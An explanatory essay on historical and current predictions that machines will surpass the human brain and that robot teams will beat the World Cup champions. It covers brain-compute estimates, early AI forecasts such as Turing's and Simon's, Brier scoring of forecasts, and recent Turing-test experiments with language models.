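# Predictions that machines will surpass the human brain and that robots will beat the World Cup champions

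## The two predictions and how to judge them

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when a machine will surpass the human brain. Some of the predicted dates have already passed, and others are decades away. RoboCup is a yearly international robot competition best known for its football leagues. Since the late 1990s, its organisers have aimed for a team of robots to beat the reigning World Cup champions by 2050, which is still more than twenty years away.

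The prediction that machines will surpass the human brain is about thought. In the usual version, machines first roughly match people at intellectual work, such as proving theorems or writing software, and then outperform them. Researchers call the first stage human-level machine intelligence, though they define it in different ways. "Artificial brain" is a looser term. Some writers use it for a machine that copies the brain's structure, others for one that matches its computing power or its abilities. A program running in a data centre could meet any of these descriptions without moving a physical object.

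The football prediction is about machines that combine thinking with physical action. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) says the challenge was to "marry body and brain". A player has to see the ball, guess where a defender is heading, choose a pass and strike it, all while running on two legs. RoboCup's *Objective* contrasts this with chess, where the position stays still while a player thinks, both sides see all of it, and one controller moves every piece. In football, the situation changes continuously, each robot senses only part of it, and control is spread across the team.

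People pair the two claims partly because their dates are close. Prokopenko and Budden (2015), in *Is humanity just a phase in a robotic evolution?*, noted that many futurists expected a "technological singularity" by 2045, meaning AI so sophisticated that no distinction between humans and machines remains. Prokopenko and Budden paired this with the robots' victory over the champions, predicted for five years later. The pairing also raises the question of how much a machine can achieve by thinking alone. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Peter Stone, a computer scientist active in RoboCup, asked in the World Economic Forum's *Robot football* (2022) whether machines would also win at football, or whether the demands of perception, speed and agility would prevent it.

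Prokopenko and Budden expected a lasting gap between software and hardware, arguing that software can improve quickly inside a network of computers, while physical law slows improvements in sensors, motors and processors. If they are right, a machine could surpass the brain years before any robot beats a professional footballer, and an accurate forecast of one event would be little help in predicting the other.

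### Neurons, operations and humanoids

Many predicted dates for machine intelligence start from a count of what the brain's neurons do each second. A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* explains that chemical signals from other cells reach the neuron's branching extensions and change its electric charge. If the change passes a threshold, a pulse runs down a longer extension and releases chemicals that act on the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse.

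Textbooks usually say the human brain has 86 billion neurons. The mathematician Alain Goriely traced that number to a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), he calculated that those four brains show only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains points to between 61 and 73 billion. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and a total of about 150 trillion.

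Engineers measure a computer's speed in operations per second, and most often in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in a form like scientific notation. To compare a brain with a computer, researchers commonly treat each pulse that crosses a synapse as an operation and multiply three quantities: neurons, connections per neuron, and pulses per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected about a dozen sums of this kind. The physicist Max Tegmark took 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections each and one pulse a second, which gives

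10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁵ operations per second,

or a million billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed half as many connections, a hundred pulses a second and five bits of information in each signal, and arrived at about 10¹⁷. The method is the same and the answers differ a hundredfold, mostly because of the firing rate. Goriely's correction to the neuron count, by comparison, moves the result by less than a factor of two.

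Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible as enough to match what the brain can do. Hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as such an estimate assigns to the brain, is easy to date. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was already above Carlsmith's whole range in 2020. He warned that this did not mean machines as capable as the brain would arrive soon, because somebody still had to create the software. For tasks that need a body, his estimate covers only the brain's share of the work.

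A humanoid is a robot with two legs, two arms and a head, in roughly human proportions. In RoboCup's Kid-size league, for small robots that each team designs itself, the rules limit the dimensions of certain body segments to keep the robots human in shape, according to *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025). RoboCup's *2006 Competition in Bremen / Humanoid League* describes robots in the wider league as having "human-like senses" as well as a human-like body. An autonomous robot acts during play without human control. At the 2026 competition in Incheon, South Korea, people only relayed the referee's commands, according to Saklani's *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds*.

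The last term, success criterion, matters most for judging predictions. It is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a predicted event has happened. At the Incheon competition on 5 July 2026, two teams of eleven humanoid robots played what RoboCup announced as the first full match of that kind. DFKI, a German research centre that runs the winning team jointly with the University of Bremen, reported that the match lasted one half. Without a success criterion, it is unclear whether this match fulfils a prediction of "a full eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots by the end of 2026". It does if "full" refers to the number of players, but not if it includes ninety minutes of play. "Surpass the brain" and "beat the champions" are much more open to interpretation.

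### Predictions, goals and probabilities

A prediction is a claim that something will happen by a certain time, while a goal is an intention to try to make it happen by then. People often confuse the two. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook by the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, and goals as "what you would like to have happen". The chapter adds that people too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

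RoboCup's organisers call their 2050 date a goal, but Prokopenko and Budden described the robots' victory as "predicted" for that year. Manuela Veloso, one of RoboCup's founders, was more careful. "It's hard to predict what will happen in 2050," she said in The New Daily's *Could robots soon beat humans in a World Cup?* (2014), though she maintained that the field was on the right path. If the robots lose in 2050, RoboCup will have missed a target rather than made a false prediction. The organisers did justify the fifty-year span by analogy with earlier long projects, and anyone can check that reasoning as they would check a forecaster's.

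Most people who work toward the goal do not expect to reach it. Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, surveyed 39 people from the RoboCup community, who had been involved for nine and a half years on average. Asked who would win if humans played robots in 2050, 27 expected the humans to win, eight expected the robots to win and four expected a draw. The sample is small, its members volunteered through mailing lists, and they answered before the advances of 2026. The survey is still good evidence that people can work for years toward a goal they do not expect to reach.

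Each respondent named the most likely result without having to say how likely it was, so the robots' 21 per cent share of the answers (eight of 39) is not an estimate of their chance of winning. If all 39 respondents had given the robots a 40 per cent chance and the humans a 55 per cent chance, they would all have named the humans, and the robots' share would have been zero.

Adding a probability to a prediction shows how confident the forecaster is. Carlsmith, for instance, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. He presented these probabilities as his personal confidence, since there is no record of many brains and machines from which to calculate a frequency.

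There are also forecasts for football on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' estimates of how likely an event is by various dates. The combined forecast for *When will robots win a game of association football* (2023) gave robots a 25 per cent chance of winning by July 2036, 50 per cent by December 2044 and 75 per cent by July 2058. On a related question, forecasters saw a 55 per cent chance that RoboCup will announce before 2050 that robots have beaten professional players. Only nine people had contributed to the forecast of the date, and the event is easier than RoboCup's goal because the professionals need not be world champions. These forecasts therefore do not contradict the pessimism that Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues found.

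### Three questions and a score

Readers can judge a dated prediction by whether the event happened, how far off the date was, and whether the stated reason held. The last test distinguishes foresight from luck, since a forecaster can name the right year for a reason that turns out to be false.

A prediction can be right about an event but far off on its date, as an old bet on chess shows. In 1968 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie bet that a program would beat the Scottish champion David Levy within ten years. The Register (2010) quoted Claude Sammut, an Australian computer scientist who has managed RoboCup teams, as saying that it took nearly thirty. The size of the error depends on what counts as success. Sammut's figure fits the computer Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the bet was about beating Levy, a weaker player. Sammut's account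 gives no reason for the prediction, so only the event and the date can be checked.

Many predictions should be marked "not yet due" because their deadline has not passed, though some can be settled early. If an event happens before 2050, it confirms an enthusiast's prediction that it would happen by 2050 and refutes a sceptic's prediction that it would not happen before 2050. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic's prediction stays open until 2050 begins, and the enthusiast's until 2050 ends.

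An invented example shows the whole procedure. In 2010 an engineer says there is a 70 per cent chance that, by the end of 2020, a robot will fold a mixed basket of laundry in a stranger's home in under ten minutes. Her reason is that touch sensors will become as sensitive as a fingertip. A robot first does this in 2024, using coarse grippers and ordinary cameras. The event happened, but four years late on a ten-year forecast. Her reason was wrong, because the robot succeeded without the sensors she was counting on.

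The Brier score can also measure the accuracy of her 70 per cent forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. Her score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A colleague who had said 20 per cent would score (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete certainty in the wrong direction.

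| Stated probability | Score if the event happens in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a long-run average above 0.25 is worse than professing ignorance. Squaring the gap also removes any advantage in exaggerating. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. Her expected score is

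*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*q* − *p*)² depends on her forecast, and it is smallest when she states the true chance, *q* = *p*. The other term is the penalty for the event's unpredictability, which even a perfect forecaster incurs.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because 70 per cent forecasts should miss three times in ten. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the engineer made ten forecasts at 70 per cent and seven came true, her calibration would be exact, but her average score would be 0.21, only modestly better than always saying 50 per cent. The score also does not measure the length of a delay. Her laundry forecast would earn the same 0.49 if the robot had arrived in 2060, so judging the date requires a separate question.

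Most of the famous predictions have no probability attached, so they have no Brier score unless the reader supplies a number. Treating a flat "will" as 100 per cent is harsh on people who may have meant "probably". The Metaculus forecast is 55 per cent, so it can be scored directly when it comes due. It will score about 0.20 if RoboCup announces a win over professionals before 2050 and about 0.30 if it does not.

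## The case from early programs: human-level machines within a generation

In 1950 the world had a handful of electronic computers, which did little besides arithmetic. By 1957 one program could find proofs in logic, another could play a fair game of checkers, and a third could compose music. Several leading researchers concluded that machines would match the human mind within a generation, and they gave dates for when it would happen.

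### Proofs and rules of thumb

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the most impressive of these programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

A computer could in principle find such proofs by deriving everything that follows from the axioms until it reached the theorem, but the number of derived statements grows too fast for this to be practical. The Logic Theorist worked backward instead. To prove B, it searched for a known statement of the form "A implies B". If A matched an axiom, the proof was complete. If not, the program tried to prove A in the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon called such methods heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search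 but do not guarantee success.

People use rules of thumb too, so the program could also be a theory of human thinking. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how well a person does a given task and explain which mental processes they use. A program that solves the task by the same steps would do both.

There was a good case for early dates. A digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any other machine that moves between definite states, so nobody had to invent a new kind of machine for each kind of thinking. The Logic Theorist showed that computers could work on symbols as well as quantities, and words, plans and chess positions are all symbols. A few researchers had taken computers from arithmetic to proofs within a few years, and the machines were about to get much faster.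 Many of these researchers also believed that intelligence had a common core. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a history of the field that says the first researchers expected that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand human intellect in general.

All of this depended on something nobody could check in 1957, namely that methods which solved small problems would also solve large ones.

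### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing made his prediction before any of these programs existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

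Turing's dated prediction was more modest. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Such an interrogator could still do clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Later writers often took 70 per cent as the test's pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure belongs only to the prediction. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

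He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he did offer some arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that most of it held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹, about half of what it would take to store the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Speed did not worry him, because the parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The hard part was writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would write

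60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is enough to fill the store if they never threw anything away.

Turing added that "some more expeditious method seems desirable." He proposed writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it with rewards, punishments and instruction in language. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and change the design.

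### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. He had written the speech with Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces much of it. Simon said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". As evidence he cited a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, the Logic Theorist, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, whose music a competent judge had found "aesthetically interesting". He warned that successful examples were "still very few".

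Four predictions followed, all for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

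Bellman was right about the dates, at least. No computer was anywhere near the chess title in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Kasparov, until May 1997, by 3½ games to 2½. That was thirty-nine and a half years after the speech, about four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed.

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It generated every legal move from the current position, then the possible replies, then the answers to those replies, forming a tree. It scored the position at the end of each branch on factors such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Then it worked back up the tree, picking the highest score where it was Deep Blue's turn and the lowest where it was Kasparov's. It chose the move with the best outcome against the strongest replies it could find.

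A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Deep Blue examined around 200 million a second, so this would have taken three hours. But a program can skip most of these positions. Once it finds a reply showing that a move loses the queen for nothing, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it happens to examine the best moves first, this cuts the number of positions to about twice 35⁴, or three million. Deep Blue could examine that many in less than a fiftieth of a second, and it used the remaining time to look further ahead.

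Simon and Newell's reasoning was partly right, since Deep Blue used heuristics to score positions. But they had expected programs to succeed by solving problems as people do, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster can do. This disappointed John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi recalls McCarthy's complaint that Deep Blue won by sheer computing power and lacked an expert player's understanding of the game.

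The theorem also took about four times as long as predicted, even on a generous reading. In 1996 a program by William McCune, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But people had posed the problem, so the computer only proved the theorem and didn't discover it, and its importance is debatable. That criticism doesn't apply to the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, but by then the prediction was almost sixty years overdue.

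The music prediction is hard to score because Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to agree, or what counted as considerable value. If one sympathetic judge were enough, the ILLIAC had nearly met the standard before the speech. In the 1990s, some listeners mistook pieces by the composer David Cope's program for Bach. That is a better claim to success, but it came thirty years late. The prediction about psychology failed. Many psychologists began to describe the mind as an information processor, but few wrote their theories as programs.

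Taken as certainties, the predictions about chess, the theorem and psychology each earn a Brier score of 1.

### Any work that a man can do

Simon's best-known prediction was the broader one that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, as Vardi does, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact.

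Comparative advantage, however, depends on relative productivity. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as a person at keeping accounts and twice as good at mending roofs. It is more productive to have the machine keep the accounts and the person mend the roofs, even though the machine is better at both. Simon's qualification therefore limits his forecast of who would do which jobs, but not his claim about what machines could do. That claim was false in 1985, when no machine could do the work of a plumber or a novelist.

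The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more careful about uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain, meaning a machine with the brain's abilities, would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He expected that once a machine was good enough, it would design a better one, progress would "explode", and people would no longer need to work. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

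Nobody built the machine Good predicted. Because he claimed only a probability above one half, his Brier score could be as low as 0.25, much better than Simon's. Muehlhauser found that Good's central date moved from 1979, in his 1959 forecast, to 1978 in 1962 and about 1994 in 1970, though the events he described differ slightly. Good's reasoning about self-improving machines was not tested in that period, because it applies only once somebody has built the first one.

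Marvin Minsky, who led the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". The word "may" makes this impossible to refute. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, when computers such as Deep Blue could play chess but could not hold a conversation. Minsky had changed his mind long before then. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes him as saying in 1982 that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever taken on.

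An even bolder prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the article's subject, the robot Shakey, and greatly exaggerated its abilities. Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article's report that other researchers expected such a machine to take fifteen years is no more reliable. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, 42 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than fifty years.

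### Playing the imitation game

By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about the 10⁹ binary digits of memory that Turing had specified, but no program could use them to pass for a person. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019 without awarding its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges. A judge at one of the early contests wrote in American Heritage that a couple of questions were always enough to tell a program from a person. One program, when asked how it felt about declawing cats, replied that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

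In 2014 the organisers of a test in Turing's memory announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for the rules of the game. That is a fair objection to the word "passed", but Turing's 70 per cent figure is the right one for scoring his prediction. A better reason for doubt is that the chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its bad answers to age and language.

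The results became much stronger with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. In an online game that opened in 2023, over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. According to *Who are you?*, they recognised the models only 60 per cent of the time. But each player talked to just one partner instead of comparing two, as Turing's interrogator does.

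Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, restored the comparison. In experiments first reported in 2025, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then chose which was human. The 284 participants, who were psychology students in San Diego and paid volunteers from the website Prolific, took turns as interrogator and human witness. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games the models received a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In a later experiment with 205 other people, games lasted fifteen minutes and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

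| Machine | Time limit | Interrogators chose the machine as human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 min | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa with persona | 5 min | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa without persona | 5 min | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 min | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 min | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 min | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 min | 59% | 41% |
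| LLaMa with persona | 15 min | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 min | 17% | 83% |

Turing's prediction requires interrogators to be right no more than 70 per cent of the time (last column). GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met this threshold even without the persona, so the prediction came true about seventy-five years after the paper instead of fifty. Among the founders' predictions that came true, this one has the smallest error relative to the time span forecast. The threshold was also low, since interrogators facing ELIZA among the Prolific volunteers were right 73 per cent of the time, only three points above it, though some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a modern AI.

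Whether the models passed the test itself is more contested. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a perfect imitation would win half the time, so a machine that wins more often reveals a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human being, and a machine can fit that idea better than most real people do. This seems right, but it means the game measures how human a machine appears rather than how intelligent it is. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and mostly made small talk.

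Temtsin and colleagues think five minutes is too short for a Turing test. They let interrogators take as long as they liked, about fourteen minutes on average, and 36 out of 37 identified the machine. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and only 16 out of 37 interrogators were right. But their machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and they instructed it to write in formal language, which would not have helped it pass for a student. They also found that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, LLaMa won 65 per cent of the five-minute games among Prolific volunteers and 56 per cent of the longer ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

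A Finnish experiment is also evidence against the time limit as the explanation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt, and they expected the model to fail because models see much less Finnish than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 judgements made on that ground were correct. The sample is small and the judges asked only about five questions each, but they had plenty of time and still did no better than guessing.

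If this counts as passing, Turing also made a forecast that was too late. In a 1952 radio discussion, two years after the forecast that proved too early, he said that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass the test, which meant 2052 at the earliest.

His prediction about language had not come true by the end of the century. Vardi reports that in 2011, after an IBM computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the philosopher John Searle still insisted that IBM had not invented "a computer that can think".

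### Why the dates were too early

Turing had noticed one of the main difficulties. At every stage of a logical argument, he wrote, there is "a very large number of alternative steps", and choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Suppose that each step of a proof allows ten choices. A five-step proof is one of 10⁵ possible sequences, and a computer that checks a million a second will find it within a tenth of a second. A twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰, and the same computer would need about three million years to check them all. A heuristic that eliminates half the choices at each step reduces this to about three years, but a thirty-step proof would still take tens of millions of years. Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion.

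The early successes were misleading, since a method could look general on short problems and be useless on slightly longer ones. Newell and Simon followed the Logic Theorist with a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver, and gave it up in 1967. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who remembered that MIT's laboratory seemed to be in "explosive growth" when he first visited in 1974. A few years later, Hillis found that applying its methods to larger problems "didn't seem to work".

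The founders also underestimated how much people know. A story might say that Tom left his ice cream on the wall, went to play, and cried when he came back. To explain why he cried, a program needs to know that ice cream melts, that Tom wanted to eat it, and that children cry when they are disappointed. Writers leave such facts out because readers already know them. According to American Heritage, no program in the 1970s came close to understanding a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making related objections since the 1960s. The company Cycorp later collected millions of everyday facts and rules by hand, but this did not produce a machine with common sense.

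Large language models got much of this knowledge from text, on a scale that Turing did not foresee. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each took up one binary digit, they would need 400 times the storage that Turing thought sufficient, and each usually takes sixteen. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, more than a hundred thousand times the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. No such collection existed in computer-readable form until people had spent years filling the internet. Turing also thought that computers were probably fast enough already. To produce one word or piece of a word, LLaMa performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about 800 billion operations. At a thousand operations a second, a fair speed for 1950, that would take twenty-five years.

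Vardi asks whether Simon was right "even if his timing was off", and much supports that defence. Computers did beat the chess champion, prove important theorems and pass for people in conversation. Anyone who said in 1957 that machines could never do these things was more seriously wrong than Simon. But if we ignore the date, a prediction can never fail, because there is always more time for it to come true. People also acted on the dates. Muehlhauser cites a claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

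The defence is strongest for Turing, because his reasoning held up better than his numbers. He doubted that people could write the program by hand in a reasonable time and proposed teaching a machine instead. The models that win the imitation game learned from examples and rewards. Turing also expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is true of the engineers who train language models.

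## The case from computing power: reading the date off a curve

Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough to imitate a person, and in the 1970s John McCarthy still believed that existing machines were powerful enough. His student, the roboticist Hans Moravec, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even to judge depth from pairs of images in real time, which is a small part of what a nervous system does. McCarthy was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", but Moravec was waiting for faster computers, and computer speed had been rising steadily enough to forecast.

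His method starts with an estimate of how many operations per second a computer needs to do what the brain does. The forecaster then plots how much speed people can afford each year, extends the curve, and reads off the year in which it reaches the estimate. That year is the date of hardware parity. If the brain needs *B* operations per second, an affordable computer performs *C*, and speed doubles every *T* years, then

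years to parity = *T* × log₂(*B* / *C*).

In 1998 a robotics program typically had about 500 million instructions per second, and Moravec estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁴. That is 200,000 times as much, or between seventeen and eighteen doublings. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every twelve months in the late 1990s. Computers would match the brain in about 2033 at the slowest rate, 2024 at the middle rate and 2016 at the fastest.

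If matching the brain takes a hundred times more computing power than Moravec thought, that adds fewer than seven doublings, so the date moves back by seven to thirteen years. The method's great attraction is that even a very large mistake about the brain causes only a modest mistake about the date, as long as computers keep improving at the expected rate.

### From the retina to the whole brain

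The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that engineers had learned to reproduce. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it to convert nerve tissue into computing speed. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

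10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The estimate depends heavily on scaling by volume. By the paper's figures, the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would give 10¹². Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimate had been rising for years, from 10¹² in 1974, when he compared switching operations in brains and circuits, to 10¹³ in the 1980s.

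Moravec also checked the result against chess. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured this, and if the estimate for the brain had been a hundred times higher, a three-thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

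Moravec's artificial brain would match the brain's abilities without copying its structure. His total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

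In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from three parts of it that researchers had partly reproduced. Moravec's estimate from the retina gave 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needed 10¹¹, and the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which again suggested about 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed 10⁸, which scales up to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil then chose 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side. He is often credited with reaching about 10¹⁶ by multiplying neurons, connections and firing rates, a method he used in a 1999 book.

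The multiplication appears in the 2005 book for another purpose. Kurzweil took 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and allowed each connection to reset every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ signals per second.

He then allowed about 1,000 calculations per signal to capture what happens inside a neuron, which brings the total to about 10¹⁹. This is his estimate for "uploading" a particular person, with their memories and personality. By his estimates, copying a brain's structure in this way takes a thousand times more computing than building a machine that matches its abilities.

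Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gave less weight to estimates scaled up from one region of the brain. He noted that the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and that it is uncertain how much computing would reproduce everything the retina does. Some newer models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considered them weak evidence.

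He also looked for an upper limit in physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more operations than that. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing anything, but it was one reason he thought a requirement above 10²¹ unlikely.

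### Today's machines against the estimates

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022 and still used by analysts as a unit of AI computing, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Newer chips are a few times faster. The fastest supercomputer in the November 2026 ranking was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That ranking uses more precise 64-bit arithmetic, and Moravec counted instructions instead of FLOP/s, so these figures are comparable only to within about a factor of ten.

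| Estimate | Operations per second | H100 chips needed | Brains LineShine could match |
|---|---|---|---|
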